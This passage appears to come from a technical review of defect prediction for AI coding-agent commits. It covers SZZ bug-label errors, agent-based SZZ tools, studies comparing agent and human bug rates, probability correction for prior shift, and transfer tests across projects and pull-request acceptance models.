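The AUC for detecting Copilot commits fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, then later recovered. The reported cause of the drop is that fewer Copilot commits carried the template text from its squash merges. The recovery doesn't fit the steady decline that "half-life" suggests. Training on a longer history helped with Claude Code but not with Copilot. A team that uses a detector would need to keep checking it against commits of known authorship.

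### Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

The bug label usually comes from SZZ, which works backwards from bug fixes. For example, a function that averages a list of prices might crash if the list is empty.

| Commit | Author | The last line of the function afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January: add the function | Developer | `return total / len(values)` |
| February: rename a variable | Agent | `return total / len(prices)` |
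| March: fix crash on empty list | Developer | `return total / max(len(prices), 1)` |

SZZ identifies the March commit as a fix from its message and traces the line it replaced to the agent's February commit. It therefore labels the February commit bug-inducing and the January commit clean. Both labels are wrong, because the crash has been possible since January and renaming a variable did not affect it.

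If the developer had instead fixed the crash by inserting a new check, `if not prices: return 0`, above the old line, the fix would have removed no lines. SZZ would have had nothing to trace, and both earlier commits would have counted as clean. Both would also count as clean under most versions of SZZ if a user had reported the crash in January. These versions discard any suspect commit newer than the bug report, so they would drop the February commit and have no suspects left.

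Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh, in *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, counted the commits that SZZ cannot connect, which they call "ghost commits", in 14 Apache projects. In the median project, 7.6% of fixes only added lines, most often a missing check like the one above. For another 5.5% of fixes, filters removed every suspect commit. In addition, 2.7% of all commits only removed lines. SZZ can never trace a bug to these commits, even if one deleted something important, because they added no lines for it to trace.

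Identifying bug-fixing commits, the step before tracing, is even less accurate. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, checked data from 38 Apache projects and found that only about half of the commits that SZZ treats as bug fixes actually fix bugs. SZZ also misses about a fifth of the real fixes. For every 100 real fixes, it would therefore find about 80 and wrongly include roughly 80 other commits. One reason is that developers file many improvements and other requests as bugs, with 0.74 such reports for every genuine bug report.

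The same study, which predicted bugs per release, found that label errors in the training data had no significant effect, but label errors in the test data could change the results significantly. In a transfer test, the agent commits are the test data, so errors in their labels may matter more than errors in the labels of the human commits.

The errors are also unlikely to be random. A false fix is more likely to trace back to a commit that wrote 500 lines than to one that wrote five, so SZZ will wrongly label large commits as buggy more often. A predictor that relies on size will then be scored as correct when it flags them. Unlike the random errors in the formula above, this would raise the measured AUC, and it could matter more for whichever group has the larger commits.

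### Using agents to find the responsible commit

In 2026, two research groups replaced the fixed line-tracing rule with language-model agents. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, built SZZ-Agent, which first runs ordinary SZZ and has an agent judge the commits it flags. If the agent finds none convincing, SZZ-Agent runs a binary search through the full history of the files in the fix, reading the code at each midpoint to decide whether the bug was already there. A simpler version worked as well or better. It gives the agent all earlier commits to those files and lets it search them for short pieces of text from the fix. For example, one kernel fix only added a null-pointer check, which leaves ordinary SZZ with nothing to trace. The agent searched for the name of the function being checked and found the commit that had introduced it.

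In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini five git search tools and up to 15 steps. They instructed the agent to look past refactorings and to check whether the bug would exist without the suspected commit.

Risse and Böhme tested 618 fixes, and Lyu and colleagues tested about 2,100. Both groups used fixes for which the commit that introduced the bug was already known. Linux developers and some GitHub developers name that commit in the fix, and earlier researchers had identified it by hand for the Apache bugs. Both groups removed the developers' references before the agents saw the fixes. The table gives F1 scores for the agents and for LLM4SZZ, the strongest earlier competitor. LLM4SZZ is a 2025 method that uses a language model in a fixed sequence of steps.

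| Study and method | Linux | GitHub, C | GitHub, Java | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risse and Böhme: original SZZ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Risse and Böhme: LLM4SZZ | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Risse and Böhme: SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Risse and Böhme: simpler version | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Lyu and colleagues: original SZZ | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Lyu and colleagues: LLM4SZZ | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
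| Lyu and colleagues: AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The two studies' scores are not comparable because Risse and Böhme calculated precision and recall for each fix and averaged them, whereas Lyu and colleagues pooled all the blamed commits. Blaming twenty commits for a single fix lowers a method's score more under pooling than under averaging, which probably explains much of the gap between the two scores for original SZZ on the Java projects.

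The improvement over older methods is large in both studies. It also held on 100 kernel fixes published after the training cutoff of Risse and Böhme's model, where SZZ-Agent scored 0.81. Lyu and colleagues found that AgentSZZ identified 64% of the responsible commits when the fix only added lines, compared with 41% for LLM4SZZ. When the responsible commit was not in the history of the files changed by the fix, the figures were 37% and 14%. AgentSZZ's reported confidence is little help in screening out mistakes, since it was high for 40 of the 50 errors the researchers examined.

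The main limitation for a transfer test is that both methods start from a genuine fix, so they don't address the finding by Herbold and colleagues that half of the supposed fixes are not bug fixes. The methods' accuracy on agent commits is also unknown, because neither study gives separate scores for bugs that agents introduced.

### How agents could bias the bug labels

The renaming example suggests that if a team has agents do its renaming and tidying, some old human bugs will be blamed on the agents. The reverse happens if people tidy up after agents. No measurement shows which is more common. The agent-based methods should reduce this bias because they can skip such edits.

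Long commit messages may also cause labelling errors, because they are more likely to contain one of the keywords that simple versions of SZZ search for. If each word had an independent 0.5% chance of being a keyword, 31% of 73-word messages would match, but only 5% of ten-word messages. Real messages are less random than this, but an agent that lists everything it did may well mention a "fixed import" in a commit that adds a feature. SZZ would then treat the whole commit as a repair and label the commits that last changed the replaced lines as buggy. These false labels would raise the apparent bug rate of agents if agents mostly edit their own code, and that of people if agents mostly edit human code. Horikawa and colleagues measured the difference in message length, but the resulting label errors have not been measured. Horikawa and colleagues also found that agents and people begin messages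 with a standard prefix such as "fix:" about equally often, so a rule that uses only the prefix may be less biased.

Some filters make authors who mostly fix bugs appear to introduce fewer bugs than they do. Suppose a pipeline never labels a fix as bug-inducing, and all authors introduce bugs in 10% of their commits, whatever the task. An agent with 60% fixes will appear to have a bug rate of 4%, and a developer with 27% fixes a rate of 7.3%. The size of this bias depends on how many of the agent's commits are fixes. It would be small in the sample that Robbes and colleagues classified, where fixes were about as common for Claude Code as for people. The filter on report dates can have a similar effect. Rezk and colleagues found that developers often link a second fix to the same bug report as the first. The first fix is newer than the report, so SZZ discards it as a suspect even if it was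 faulty. This lowers the apparent bug rate of authors who often need several attempts to fix a bug, but the study covers human projects and doesn't show whether agents need more attempts than people.

Squashing hides bugs that an author repairs within a pull request. If an agent introduces a bug in its first commit and repairs it in its third, squashing leaves the main branch with a single commit without that bug. The clean label is correct for that commit, but if a predictor flagged the first commit when the agent made it, the squashed history no longer shows that the warning was right. Agents will look safer than people if teams squash agents' pull requests more often, or if agents repair more of their bugs before merging. No published study has measured how either difference affects bug labels.

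Agents fix other errors before the first commit. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined the development of a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude wrote entirely, in 210 commits. Leith searched the session logs for failed test runs that Claude followed with an edit and a successful run, excluding cases where it had broken the code on purpose to check a test. In 15 of 105 episodes of code generation (14.3%), Claude made an error and corrected it before committing.

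Only four of the 15 errors (3.8% of the episodes) were in the tool's own logic. Eight were mistakes in new tests, and three were existing tests that Claude had not updated after a correct change. The method also finds only errors that a test caught. People correct mistakes before committing too, and Leith found no comparable figure for them, so the study cannot show that commit histories leave out more errors by agents than by people. Errors corrected before a commit don't make the labels wrong for a predictor that scores finished commits, but they matter when someone uses commit histories to compare how often agents and people make mistakes.

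Verification latency biases the comparison more clearly in agents' favour, because most agent commits are recent and their bugs have had less time to surface. Suppose that 20% of all commits introduce a bug, and that half of the bugs still hidden surface every six months. After three months, 6% of the commits will have a known bug, and after two years, 19% will. If the agent commits are three months old and the human ones two years old, agents will appear to introduce bugs about a third as often, although the true rates are equal. The size of this bias in real agent data depends on how quickly agents' bugs surface, which has not been measured.

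Researchers can give every commit the same follow-up period, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did with their 30-day window for repairs. A fixed period removes the difference in age, but the comparison is still biased if agents' and people's bugs surface at different speeds. If 30% of agents' bugs and 15% of people's surface within 30 days, a true rate of 20% in both groups will appear as 6% for agents and 3% for people. Pham and Ghaleb found that agent-written functions disappear sooner than human ones, which makes a difference in speed plausible, though they did not measure bugs. Repeating the comparison with windows of one, three and six months would show whether the difference between agents and people depends on the length of the window.

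## How often agent commits introduce bugs, and what that does to predicted probabilities

Bug labels are so unreliable that an absolute figure for how often agents introduce bugs means little. Comparisons between agents and people are more useful, because a study that uses the same method for both makes many of the same errors in both groups. Published comparisons disagree about which group does worse, partly because they measure different things.

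### Evidence of similar or lower bug rates

The most direct comparison comes from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which used SZZ to find merged pull requests with at least one bug-inducing commit. It compared 2,275 agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python repositories and time periods. It split the time between each repository's first and last agent pull request into four equal parts. Agents had a lower share of bug-inducing pull requests in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last.

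| Quarter of agent use | p-value | Cramér's V | Gap in percentage points at an overall rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 | 4.8 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 | 3.3 |
| Fourth | 0.021 | 0.068 | 5.4 |

Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, and the study calls all four values negligible. The last column converts them to percentage points, assuming that 20% of all pull requests were bug-inducing. In the fourth quarter, about 17% of agents' pull requests and 23% of people's would then be bug-inducing, a large enough difference to matter for a predictor.

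All four differences are in the same direction, and combining the tests with Stouffer's method gives a p-value of about 0.005. The lowest individual p-value, 0.021, is weak evidence on its own because it is the lowest of four. The true combined value is probably higher than 0.005, because pull requests from the same repository are not independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Change size also explains little of it, since the two groups changed almost the same number of lines overall (Cliff's delta of −0.02).

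Labelling errors could explain more of the result. In an earlier test, the SZZ implementation that the study used had a precision of 0.39, so about six in ten of the commits it labelled as bug-introducing were not. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller. If the error rate depended on who wrote the commit, it could also create a false difference.

The agents' bug-inducing share also fell between the second and third quarters (p = 0.001). The study suggests that reviewers had learned to handle agents' code or that the agents had improved. Verification latency is another possible reason, because bugs in later pull requests had less time to surface before data collection ended in November 2025. This latency affects the comparison with people less, since the human pull requests came from the same periods.

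The comparison covers only merged work. Developers merged 84% to 86% of human pull requests in each quarter, but only an estimated 64% to 68% of agent ones. A just-in-time predictor scores code on submission, before review. If reviewers tended to reject the agents' worst work, the agents' submitted code was riskier than these results suggest.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the census of 180 million repositories, examined commits instead of pull requests. It compared how often developers reverted agent and human commits in the same projects, and also used a rough substitute for SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, it found the previous commit to the same file. It then divided the agent's share of these previous commits by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio below 1 means that agent commits preceded bug fixes less often than expected from their share of all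 commits.

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug-fix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The census calls the low ratios, which appear to favour the agents, its weakest evidence. Between 15% and 46% of later commits were missing from its database, so it often identified the wrong commit as the previous one.

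The ratio also leaves out bugs that agents fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened about 70% of the verified fixes to their own code, so a count of human fixes could miss most of the evidence that agents introduce bugs.

Timing could lower the ratio further if the calculation covered each project's whole history. Suppose a project has 800 human commits from before it adopted an agent, then 100 commits by the agent and 100 by people. The agent made 10% of all commits. If 30% of human commits are bug fixes, there are 240 fixes from before adoption and 30 from after it. None of the first 240 can follow an agent commit. If half of the last 30 do, that is 15 of 270 fixes, or 5.6%. Dividing 5.6% by 10% gives a ratio of 0.56, even though the agent is no safer than the people.

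The census checked its method against line-by-line SZZ on 357 files with human bug fixes, and the two agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible in 99% of cases. But SZZ attributed the bug to an agent in only 1.1% of them, so a method that always chose a person would have agreed with SZZ about as often. The check therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works on agent commits.

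The revert rates are simpler and differ between agents, but they cover only a small part of the problem, because teams repair most bad commits without reverting them. A third measure in the census, the share of commits that mentioned bug fixes, rose in 18 of 20 projects that adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. This increase is hard to interpret, because the projects may have had more bugs, or people may have used the agent to fix a backlog of old ones.

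*Will It Survive?* followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until someone changed them or 2025 ended. Developers or agents changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, with each pull request weighted equally. The main result is that, at any given time, a still-unchanged agent line was about 17% less likely to be changed next than a still-unchanged human line in the same repository (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

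This result depends on several analysis choices and varies by agent. When each line counted equally, which gives very large pull requests most of the weight, the ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20). When the study compared only pull requests merged in the same repository and month, the ratio for the four agents other than Devin rose from 0.76 to 0.96, though few months had both agent and human pull requests.

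| Agent | Pull requests | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 491 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| Copilot | 489 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| Devin | 412 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.11 |
| Claude Code | 31 | 1.66 | 0.81 to 3.41 |
| Cursor | 44 | 1.81 | 0.91 to 3.60 |

Lines can be modified for reasons other than bugs. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' lines and 32.5% of those that modified human lines. The study found no sign that agents' code survives only because its bugs surface later. According to the study, these shares should not be read as defect rates. It classified commits by keywords in their messages, and nobody checked the classification by hand.

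### Evidence of more problems in agents' code

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter outcome, a verified repair within 30 days, and found the opposite, with agents' pull requests having 1.62 times the odds of needing one. *Will It Survive?* also cites contrary results. Xia and Miller found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more corrective maintenance, and Kraishan found that developers reverted Devin's pull requests more often.

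In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how starting from agent-written code affects an agent's success at later changes. They took tasks from four programming benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the relevant functions. An agent then rewrote the functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour without already solving the benchmark task. The same agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human version. The table gives the change in its success rate, in percentage points, when it started from agent code rather than human code.

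| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. FeatBench had only 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared, so one task changes a score there by about six points. Each difference on SWE-Bench Multilingual also amounts to one task. The results for SWE-Bench Pro are more reliable. Across all the data, agents succeeded from only one of the two starting points in 454 cases, and in 64% of these they succeeded on the human code. Each model attempted each task once per version, so some of these differences are luck.

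Standard complexity measures mostly did not explain why the agents did worse. The clearest signs were small differences in how the agent's version checked inputs and handled errors. But the human version may also have had an advantage unrelated to maintainability, because the benchmark's tasks and tests came from that code and the models may have seen it in training.

The experiment suggests that a change's risk depends partly on who wrote the code being changed. It does not measure bug rates, since both versions of the functions passed the same tests. None of the fourteen standard features records who wrote the existing code, so a predictor could underestimate the risk of later commits to agent-written files, including commits by people, though the experiment tested only changes made by agents.

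CodeRabbit's widely quoted comparison measures bugs less directly. The company examined 320 pull requests labelled as co-written with AI and 150 human ones, and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI group, as Knowles (2025) reports in *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work*. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it benefits if readers conclude that AI code needs more review. The largest difference was in readability, where AI code had three times as many issues, according to Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026). AI code also had 2.66 times as many formatting problems and twice as many naming inconsistencies. Stack Overflow says such issues won't take software offline, though they make debugging harder. A predictor trained to find bug-inducing commits should not treat them as bugs.

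CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs human code generation report* also cites a finding that incidents per pull request rose by 23.5% in a year while pull requests per author rose by 20%. That means about 48% more incidents per author. But the figures do not separate AI changes from human ones, so they cannot show which caused the incidents.

### Why the results differ

Some of these findings are compatible. Suppose agents introduce bugs in 15% of pull requests and people in 20%, but a quarter of the agents' bugs are repaired within 30 days, compared with an eighth of the people's. A study of early repairs would find them for 3.75% of agents' pull requests and 2.5% of people's, close to what Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observed, while a study with long follow-up would find a lower bug rate for agents. It is uncertain whether this explains the findings. *Will It Survive?* found no difference in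 how quickly lines changed in the first two weeks, but it counted all changes, not only repairs.

The studies also cover different agents. Codex supplied about two thirds of the agent pull requests in the dataset behind the SZZ comparison. According to the census, Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but left only 843 identifiable commits, while Claude Code left 850,157 commits and opened 5,137 pull requests. A study of pull requests therefore mostly covers Codex, which a study of commits would largely miss.

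Even the same agent does different work in pull requests than in direct commits. Among Devin's pull requests with a recognisable type, 45% were new features and 27% were fixes. Among its direct commits, 21% were features and 46% were fixes. If features are more likely than fixes to introduce bugs, Devin would have a higher bug rate in pull requests even if its code were equally good in both.

A team can't take its own agents' bug rate from these studies. The direct comparisons don't support a large difference between agent and human commits in either direction, so a team can reasonably assume equal rates until it has labelled enough of its own agent commits to estimate their bug rate.

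### Correcting the probabilities for a different bug rate

A difference in bug rates would matter even if the predictor recognised agents' bugs as well as people's. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a bug in a commit with features x are the product of two terms:

odds(bug | x) = [P(bug) / P(clean)] × [P(x | bug) / P(x | clean)]

The first term is the overall odds of a bug, and the second shows how much more typical the features are of buggy commits than of clean ones. In a pure prior shift only the first term changes, so the correction replaces the old overall odds with the new ones:

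corrected odds = predicted odds × [new rate / (1 − new rate)] ÷ [training rate / (1 − training rate)]

Suppose 25% of the human commits used to train the predictor introduced a bug, and 15% of agent commits do. The overall odds of a bug are 0.333 for the human commits and 0.176 for the agent commits, so the correction multiplies each agent commit's predicted odds by 0.176 / 0.333, or about 0.53. A predicted probability of 0.50 is odds of 1, which the correction lowers to 0.53. The corrected probability is 0.53 / 1.53, or about 0.35.

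The correction can also raise predicted probabilities. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.62 for early repairs. If that ratio applied to all bugs and 25% of human commits introduced bugs, about 35% of agent commits would.

| Predictor's score | Corrected for a 15% bug rate | Corrected for a 35% bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
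| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Without a correction for the lower bug rate, reviewers would see more false alarms. For example, suppose a predictor flags 60% of buggy commits and 20% of clean ones. If the bug rate falls from 25% to 15%, the share of its warnings that are right falls from half to about 35%, although it still catches the same share of bugs.

The new rate must come from the same kind of label as the training rate. Combining an SZZ rate of 25% for people with the 3.7% of agent pull requests that needed a verified repair within 30 days would wrongly lower a score of 0.50 to 0.10, mostly because the second definition of a bug is narrower. The training rate must also be the rate in the data used to train the model, which is 50% if the team balanced that data.

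A small sample leaves the correction uncertain. If a team labels 300 agent commits and finds that 15% introduced bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 19%. A score of 0.50 would then correct to between 0.27 and 0.41, and that range doesn't account for labelling errors.

### Ranking agent and human commits together

Correcting the predicted probabilities for a prior shift doesn't change the ranking within a group, so a team that reviews agent commits in a separate queue would read them in the same order either way.

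In a mixed queue, the correction can change the ranking because it applies only to the agent commits. Suppose the queue has 100 human commits with a score of 0.40 and 100 agent commits with a score of 0.50, and the reviewers have time for 100. If they use the uncorrected scores, they review the agent commits and can expect to find 35 bugs. After the correction, the agent commits score 0.35, so the reviewers choose the human commits and can expect to find 40 bugs. In this example, any agent commit with an uncorrected score between 0.40 and 0.56 would be wrongly ranked above the human commits.

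A predictor can therefore have a good AUC on agent commits and on human commits separately but still rank agent commits badly relative to human commits. To fix the ranking, the team has to know which commits agents wrote. Any agent commit without a visible trace of the agent keeps its uncorrected score.

### Differences in bug rates that the correction cannot fix

A different bug rate does not by itself mean the predicted probabilities need correcting. Suppose small commits introduce a bug 10% of the time and large ones 40% of the time, whoever writes them. If half of human commits are large, their bug rate is 25%. If only one in six agent commits is large, their bug rate is 15%. Only the mix of sizes differs, which is a covariate shift, and the predictor already gives the right probability for each size. Applying the prior-shift correction would lower those probabilities from 10% and 40%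 to 6% and 26%, which are both too low.

The team can catch this mistake by comparing the agents' observed bug rate with their commits' average score instead of with the bug rate in the training data. In this example, the observed rate and the average score are both 15%, so no correction is needed.

Under concept shift, predicted probabilities can be wrong for particular kinds of commits even when their average is right. In the earlier example of missed places and nonexistent names, suppose people and the agent each make equal numbers of one-file and six-file commits. The overall rates are then 11% for people and 12.5% for the agent. The prior-shift correction raises the one-file score from 1% to 1.2% and the six-file score from 21% to 23.5%. The average score is now close to the agent's overall rate, but the agent's true rates are 10% and 15%, so the one-file score is still far too low and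 the six-file score is further off than before.

### Calibration on human commits

The correction also assumes that the predictor's probabilities were right for human commits. In tests by Shahini and colleagues, DeepJIT's probabilities were off by more than 30 percentage points on average. Moving from a 25% to a 15% bug rate lowers a score of 0.50 by only 15 points, so with such a predictor, the existing error could easily be larger than the error caused by the agents' different bug rate.

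Besides Platt scaling, Shahini and colleagues tested a simpler repair called temperature scaling. Both methods take the predictor's raw output q, which for a logistic model is the logarithm of the odds, and pass an adjusted value through the logistic function σ:

Platt scaling: p = σ(α·q + β)

Temperature scaling: p = σ(q / T)

The researchers fit the parameters for Platt scaling (α and β) or temperature scaling (T) on separate labelled commits. Platt scaling helped both the CodeBERT-based predictor and DeepJIT but made little difference to LApredict. The effect of temperature scaling varied between predictors.

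The prior-shift correction is a special case of Platt scaling, with α = 1 and β equal to the logarithm of the multiplier. For a multiplier of 0.53, β is −0.64. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it has no β. It only divides q by T, so a score of 0.50, where q = 0, stays at 0.50 whatever the agents' bug rate is. A team that wants to adjust for a different bug rate needs Platt scaling or the prior-shift formula.

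A low average calibration error can also hide large errors among the few high-scoring commits, which are the ones reviewers mainly read. Most commits have low scores, so they dominate the average. Shahini and colleagues therefore also measured the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between predicted and observed bug rates in any bin.

Once the predictor is calibrated on human commits, the team can use the same bins to check whether a constant correction is enough for agent commits, by comparing predicted and observed bug rates for labelled agent commits in each bin. If the predicted odds are too high by roughly the same factor in every bin, the prior-shift correction should work. If low-scoring agent commits are riskier than predicted and high-scoring ones are safer, the relation between features and bugs has changed, and the team needs to relearn it from agent commits.

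## Tests of transfer from human commits to agent commits

A direct test of transfer would train a defect predictor on human commits, use it to score agent commits, and compare the scores with the bugs found later. No published study appears to have done this. The most likely place for such a test was the mining challenge at the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference, where about sixty short papers on the AIDev dataset of pull requests appeared. A few of them make predictions about agent pull requests, such as how much review they will need, but none appears to apply a defect predictor trained on human commits to agents' work.

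The nearest evidence lacks at least one part of such a test.

| Evidence | Outcome | Includes agents' code | Trains on one group, tests on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect predictors applied across human projects | Bugs | No | Yes |
| Models of pull-request acceptance | Merged or not | Yes | No |
| LLMVul, a dataset of AI-written functions | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Not yet |

The cross-project tests are the closest to a test of transfer from human to agent commits, because they measure how much accuracy a predictor loses on commits unlike those it learned from. The acceptance models are less relevant, since they predict a different outcome and are never trained on one group and tested on another. LLMVul would suit a transfer test of vulnerability detectors, but it has not produced a result yet.

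### Defect predictors across human projects

Kamei and colleagues' cross-project study used 11 open-source projects with between 2,955 and 98,275 commits each. They trained a random forest on each project and tested it on the other ten, which gave 110 pairings. They left out the history and experience features because a new project has no past from which to compute them, so the study did not test how author features transfer. After they removed or combined overlapping measures, six inputs remained: subsystems, files, entropy, changed lines relative to file length, average file length and the bug-fix flag.

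The median AUC over the 110 pairings was 0.68, compared with 0.78 for predictors tested on their own project. Chance is 0.5, so predictors lost about a third of their gain over chance when tested on another project. The real loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the within-project tests used random splits, which tend to inflate AUC.

A predictor's accuracy on its own project barely correlated with its accuracy on other projects (rank correlation 0.04). By analogy, a high AUC on human commits is weak evidence that a predictor will work on agent commits. Transfer also depended on direction. The predictor trained on Bugzilla did worse than chance on Maven-2, but the one trained on Maven-2 reached an AUC of 0.66 on Bugzilla. Bugzilla's short history of 4,620 commits doesn't explain this, since the predictor trained on Rhino's 2,955 commits reached AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75 on every other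 project.

Kamei and colleagues also repeated the tests without balancing the training data, and the median AUC rose slightly, to 0.71. (Their text swaps the two medians, but their tables support the order given here.) The predictor trained on Mozilla, where only 5% of commits are buggy, had an AUC of 0.77 on Rhino, where 44% are buggy, but it caught almost none of Rhino's buggy commits at a cut-off of 0.5. It ranked Rhino's commits well but gave nearly all of them scores that were too low, as one would expect from a prior shift. Neither AUC nor recall alone would have shown both the good ranking and the low scores, so a transfer test needs more than one measure.

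The study then tried several remedies and expressed each result as a percentage of the AUC that the target project's own predictor achieved.

| Remedy | Share of within-project AUC |
|---|---|
| Use the predictor from the project with the most similar feature correlations | 88% or more |
| Merge the data of the ten other projects and train one predictor | 85% to 96% |
| Average the probabilities of the ten other predictors | 85% to 99% |
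| Convert features to ranks within groups of similar projects, then merge | 56% to 84% |

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because they compare total AUC rather than gains over chance (an AUC of 0.50). If a project's own predictor reaches 0.80, 85% of that is 0.68, which keeps only 60% of the gain over chance. The lowest percentage in the last row, 56%, would be worse than chance for every project in the study.

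Merging and averaging worked best overall. The best variants of each did not perform significantly differently from within-project predictors, but with only 11 projects, the tests could easily have missed a real loss in performance. Kamei and colleagues advise against discarding data from dissimilar projects, because discarding it rarely helped and more training data usually did.

Merging ten projects probably works because together they contain more varied commits than one does. An eleventh human project would add variety to the human work, but it might not add commits that resemble an agent's, so adding agent commits is more promising. *Defect Identification, Categorization, and Repair* (2022) cites a study in which predictors trained on data from both the target project and other projects could outperform those trained on the target project alone.

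A predictor may lose more or less performance when moved from people to agents than when moved between projects. An agent that works in the same repository as the people uses the same language, edits the same files and faces the same reviewers, so its commits could be easier to predict than another project's. But all 11 projects had human authors, whose mistakes may have more in common with each other than with an agent's.

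### Models of pull-request acceptance

Studies of pull request acceptance do include agents. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses only features available when a pull request is opened. These are the length and format of the title and description, the repository's popularity and language, the time of submission, the size and spread of the change, and the type of task. The paper evaluates models on four sets of AIDev pull requests: all, human only, agent only, and equal numbers of both. Each evaluation uses five-fold cross-validation within its own set, so no model trained only on human pull requests is tested on agent ones.

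About 92% of the pull requests in the combined data had been merged, so a rule that always predicts acceptance had an F1 score of 0.957, almost the same as the random forest's 0.958. In their abstract, Pansuriya and colleagues call acceptance prediction feasible because their best models had F1 scores above 0.95. The random forest recognised only about 4 of every 82 rejected pull requests. Its AUC of 0.676 shows some ability to rank pull requests, but the AUC fell to 0.609 in the set with equal numbers of agents and people. The researchers say that acceptance was slightly easier to predict for agents, but they give no separate scores for the two groups.

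Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, fitted separate logistic regressions to 6,618 human and 33,596 agent pull requests. The 64 features describe the change, its description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues and the review. In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.878 for human pull requests and 0.960 for agent pull requests. This study also did not test either model on the other group's pull requests.

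Information about the submitter mattered most in both models, accounting for 69% of the human model's explanatory power and 76% of the agent model's. Most of this came from whether the submitter also closed the pull request, which multiplied the odds of a merge by about 219 for people and 5,419 for agents. Nobody knows this when a pull request opens, so the models explain past decisions but could not forecast new ones. The study also counts open pull requests as unmerged. Since nobody has closed those, the feature may partly record the outcome it is supposed to explain.

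Other features had opposite effects in the two groups. Each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human pull requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent ones. Ten additional comments would therefore raise the odds by 31% in the human model and lower them by 25% in the agent model. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a relation learned from human pull requests can reverse for agents. However, the result concerns acceptance rather than defects, and the two groups also differed in their repositories and tasks.

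The agents also differed from one another. An additional commit multiplied the odds of a merge by 2.11 for Copilot and 1.57 for Codex but lowered them by about 7% for Devin. If bug risk varies as much between products, a team could learn little about the agent it uses from a single transfer result for all agents.

### Why acceptance is a poor substitute for bug labels

SZZ searches a project's history for bug-inducing commits, so on the main branch it finds only commits that the project accepted. All of these count as successes in an acceptance model. Suppose a project merges 80 of 100 pull requests, and 12 of those 80 introduce a bug. Reviewers reject the other 20, six of them because of a bug. A model that predicted acceptance perfectly would label 12 of the 18 buggy pull requests as good.

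Maintainers also reject correct code, for example because they don't want the feature or someone else has already fixed the problem. Merge rates vary with the length of a pull request's description too. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 77.3% of their other ones. Among those with descriptions of up to 69 words, projects merged security-related pull requests as often as the rest. Most security-related ones had longer descriptions, and pull requests of both kinds had lower merge rates when their descriptions were long.

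A merge doesn't show that anyone looked for bugs. Siddiq and colleagues report a median review time of about seven minutes for agents' pull requests unrelated to security, and about one minute for Codex's. Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters merged their own pull requests in 78% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58% of merged human ones, so a model trained on merge decisions partly learns who merges their own work.

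Acceptance rates also differ between people and agents, but the difference doesn't necessarily reflect bugs. In the same repositories, projects merged 79.2% of security-related pull requests from people, 17.7 percentage points more than from agents. Siddiq and colleagues attribute this to closer scrutiny of agents, but also note that security-related agent pull requests vary greatly in scope. The gap could come from worse code, harder tasks or more suspicious reviewers, and acceptance data alone cannot separate these causes.

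### Vulnerability detectors and LLMVul

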